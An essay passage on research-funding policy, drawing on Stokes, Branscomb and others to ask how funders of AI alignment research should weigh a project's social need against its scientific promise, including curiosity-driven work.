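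Stokes thought that in a democracy, judgements of need have to relate to legitimate authorities such as the president and Congress, while judgements of promise require scientific expertise. He said that combining the two would take new institutions, but his talk did not describe any. He thought Vannevar Bush had combined them very well as a research administrator, despite what Bush's report said about basic science.

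In *The False Dichotomy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), Lewis Branscomb, a physicist who worked on science policy, describes what can happen when a government leaves researchers to judge what is needed. He recalls that the Mansfield Amendment of 1970 barred defence funding for research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The defence agencies responded by making academic scientists document the military value of their proposals, but most of the scientists knew too little about military needs to do more than speculate.

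Branscomb thinks the agencies should have made that case themselves. He prefers the approach of the National Institutes of Health, whose managers defend both the goal of treating disease and the strategy of funding basic biology. Holton and Sonnert similarly want the government to choose areas of national interest and then award grants within them on scientific merit, without making researchers prove that each project is useful.

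This arrangement reduces the number of impact stories but doesn't remove the need for them. The funder writes one for a whole area, so researchers in that area don't have to write their own. That would address much of Ngo's concern about how such stories affect researchers.

Alignment is a harder case than medicine, though. Interpretability could easily qualify as an area of need, and work on reconstruction error would have done well on scientific merit because the technical scores were improving. The funder's impact story would have been true of interpretability as a whole but nearly irrelevant to that particular project. Alignment researchers also tend to know much more about the danger they are working on than a physicist in 1970 knew about military operations, so excusing them from judging need would waste some of the best available knowledge.

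If the same few experts decide both which dangers matter and which methods are promising, they may favour the dangers that their methods could address. Companies and charities pay for much alignment research, so the people who judge its social need often have no public authority to do so. A funder could at least ask different people for the two judgements and have them write their answers separately. The funder would then know whether a project was rejected because its problem seemed unimportant or because its method seemed unpromising.

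### Research without a problem in view

Some people would also fund research that meets neither of the weak demands. The researchers may know exactly what they don't understand, but they can't name a practical problem that this ignorance keeps anyone from solving. Branscomb, who mainly wanted more research with a social goal, still thought the government should exempt part of its research budget from the usual weighing of costs and near-term benefits. He argued that curiosity-driven research creates opportunities nobody can predict, and that the next generation of scientists should train with intensely curious people.

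Unpredictability by itself favours neither basic nor practical research. Shaw points out that if nobody can foresee the uses of basic research, nobody can foresee the basic discoveries that will come from practical research either. The possibility of a few enormous successes also favours neither. Training is a better reason to support basic research, because students can learn how to investigate a question properly even if the answer turns out to be useless.

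In Stokes's scheme, this research belongs in Bohr's cell, or in the unnamed one if it seeks only particular facts. Neither placement is a reason to refuse a grant, but the researcher shouldn't call the work use-inspired, and anyone who funds it needs a reason from outside the scheme.

According to Pesquisa FAPESP, Stokes argued that supporting research with social objectives takes no public money away from pure research and strengthens the case for public investment in science as a whole. That may be true when a legislature can raise total funding, but when an alignment charity has a fixed budget, a grant to study neural networks out of fascination uses money that could have paid for a study of scheming.

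Such a charity might reasonably leave most pure research to universities and national science agencies, which already support a good deal of it. The best reason to make an exception would be that those institutions neglect a subject, as they may neglect some of agent foundations.
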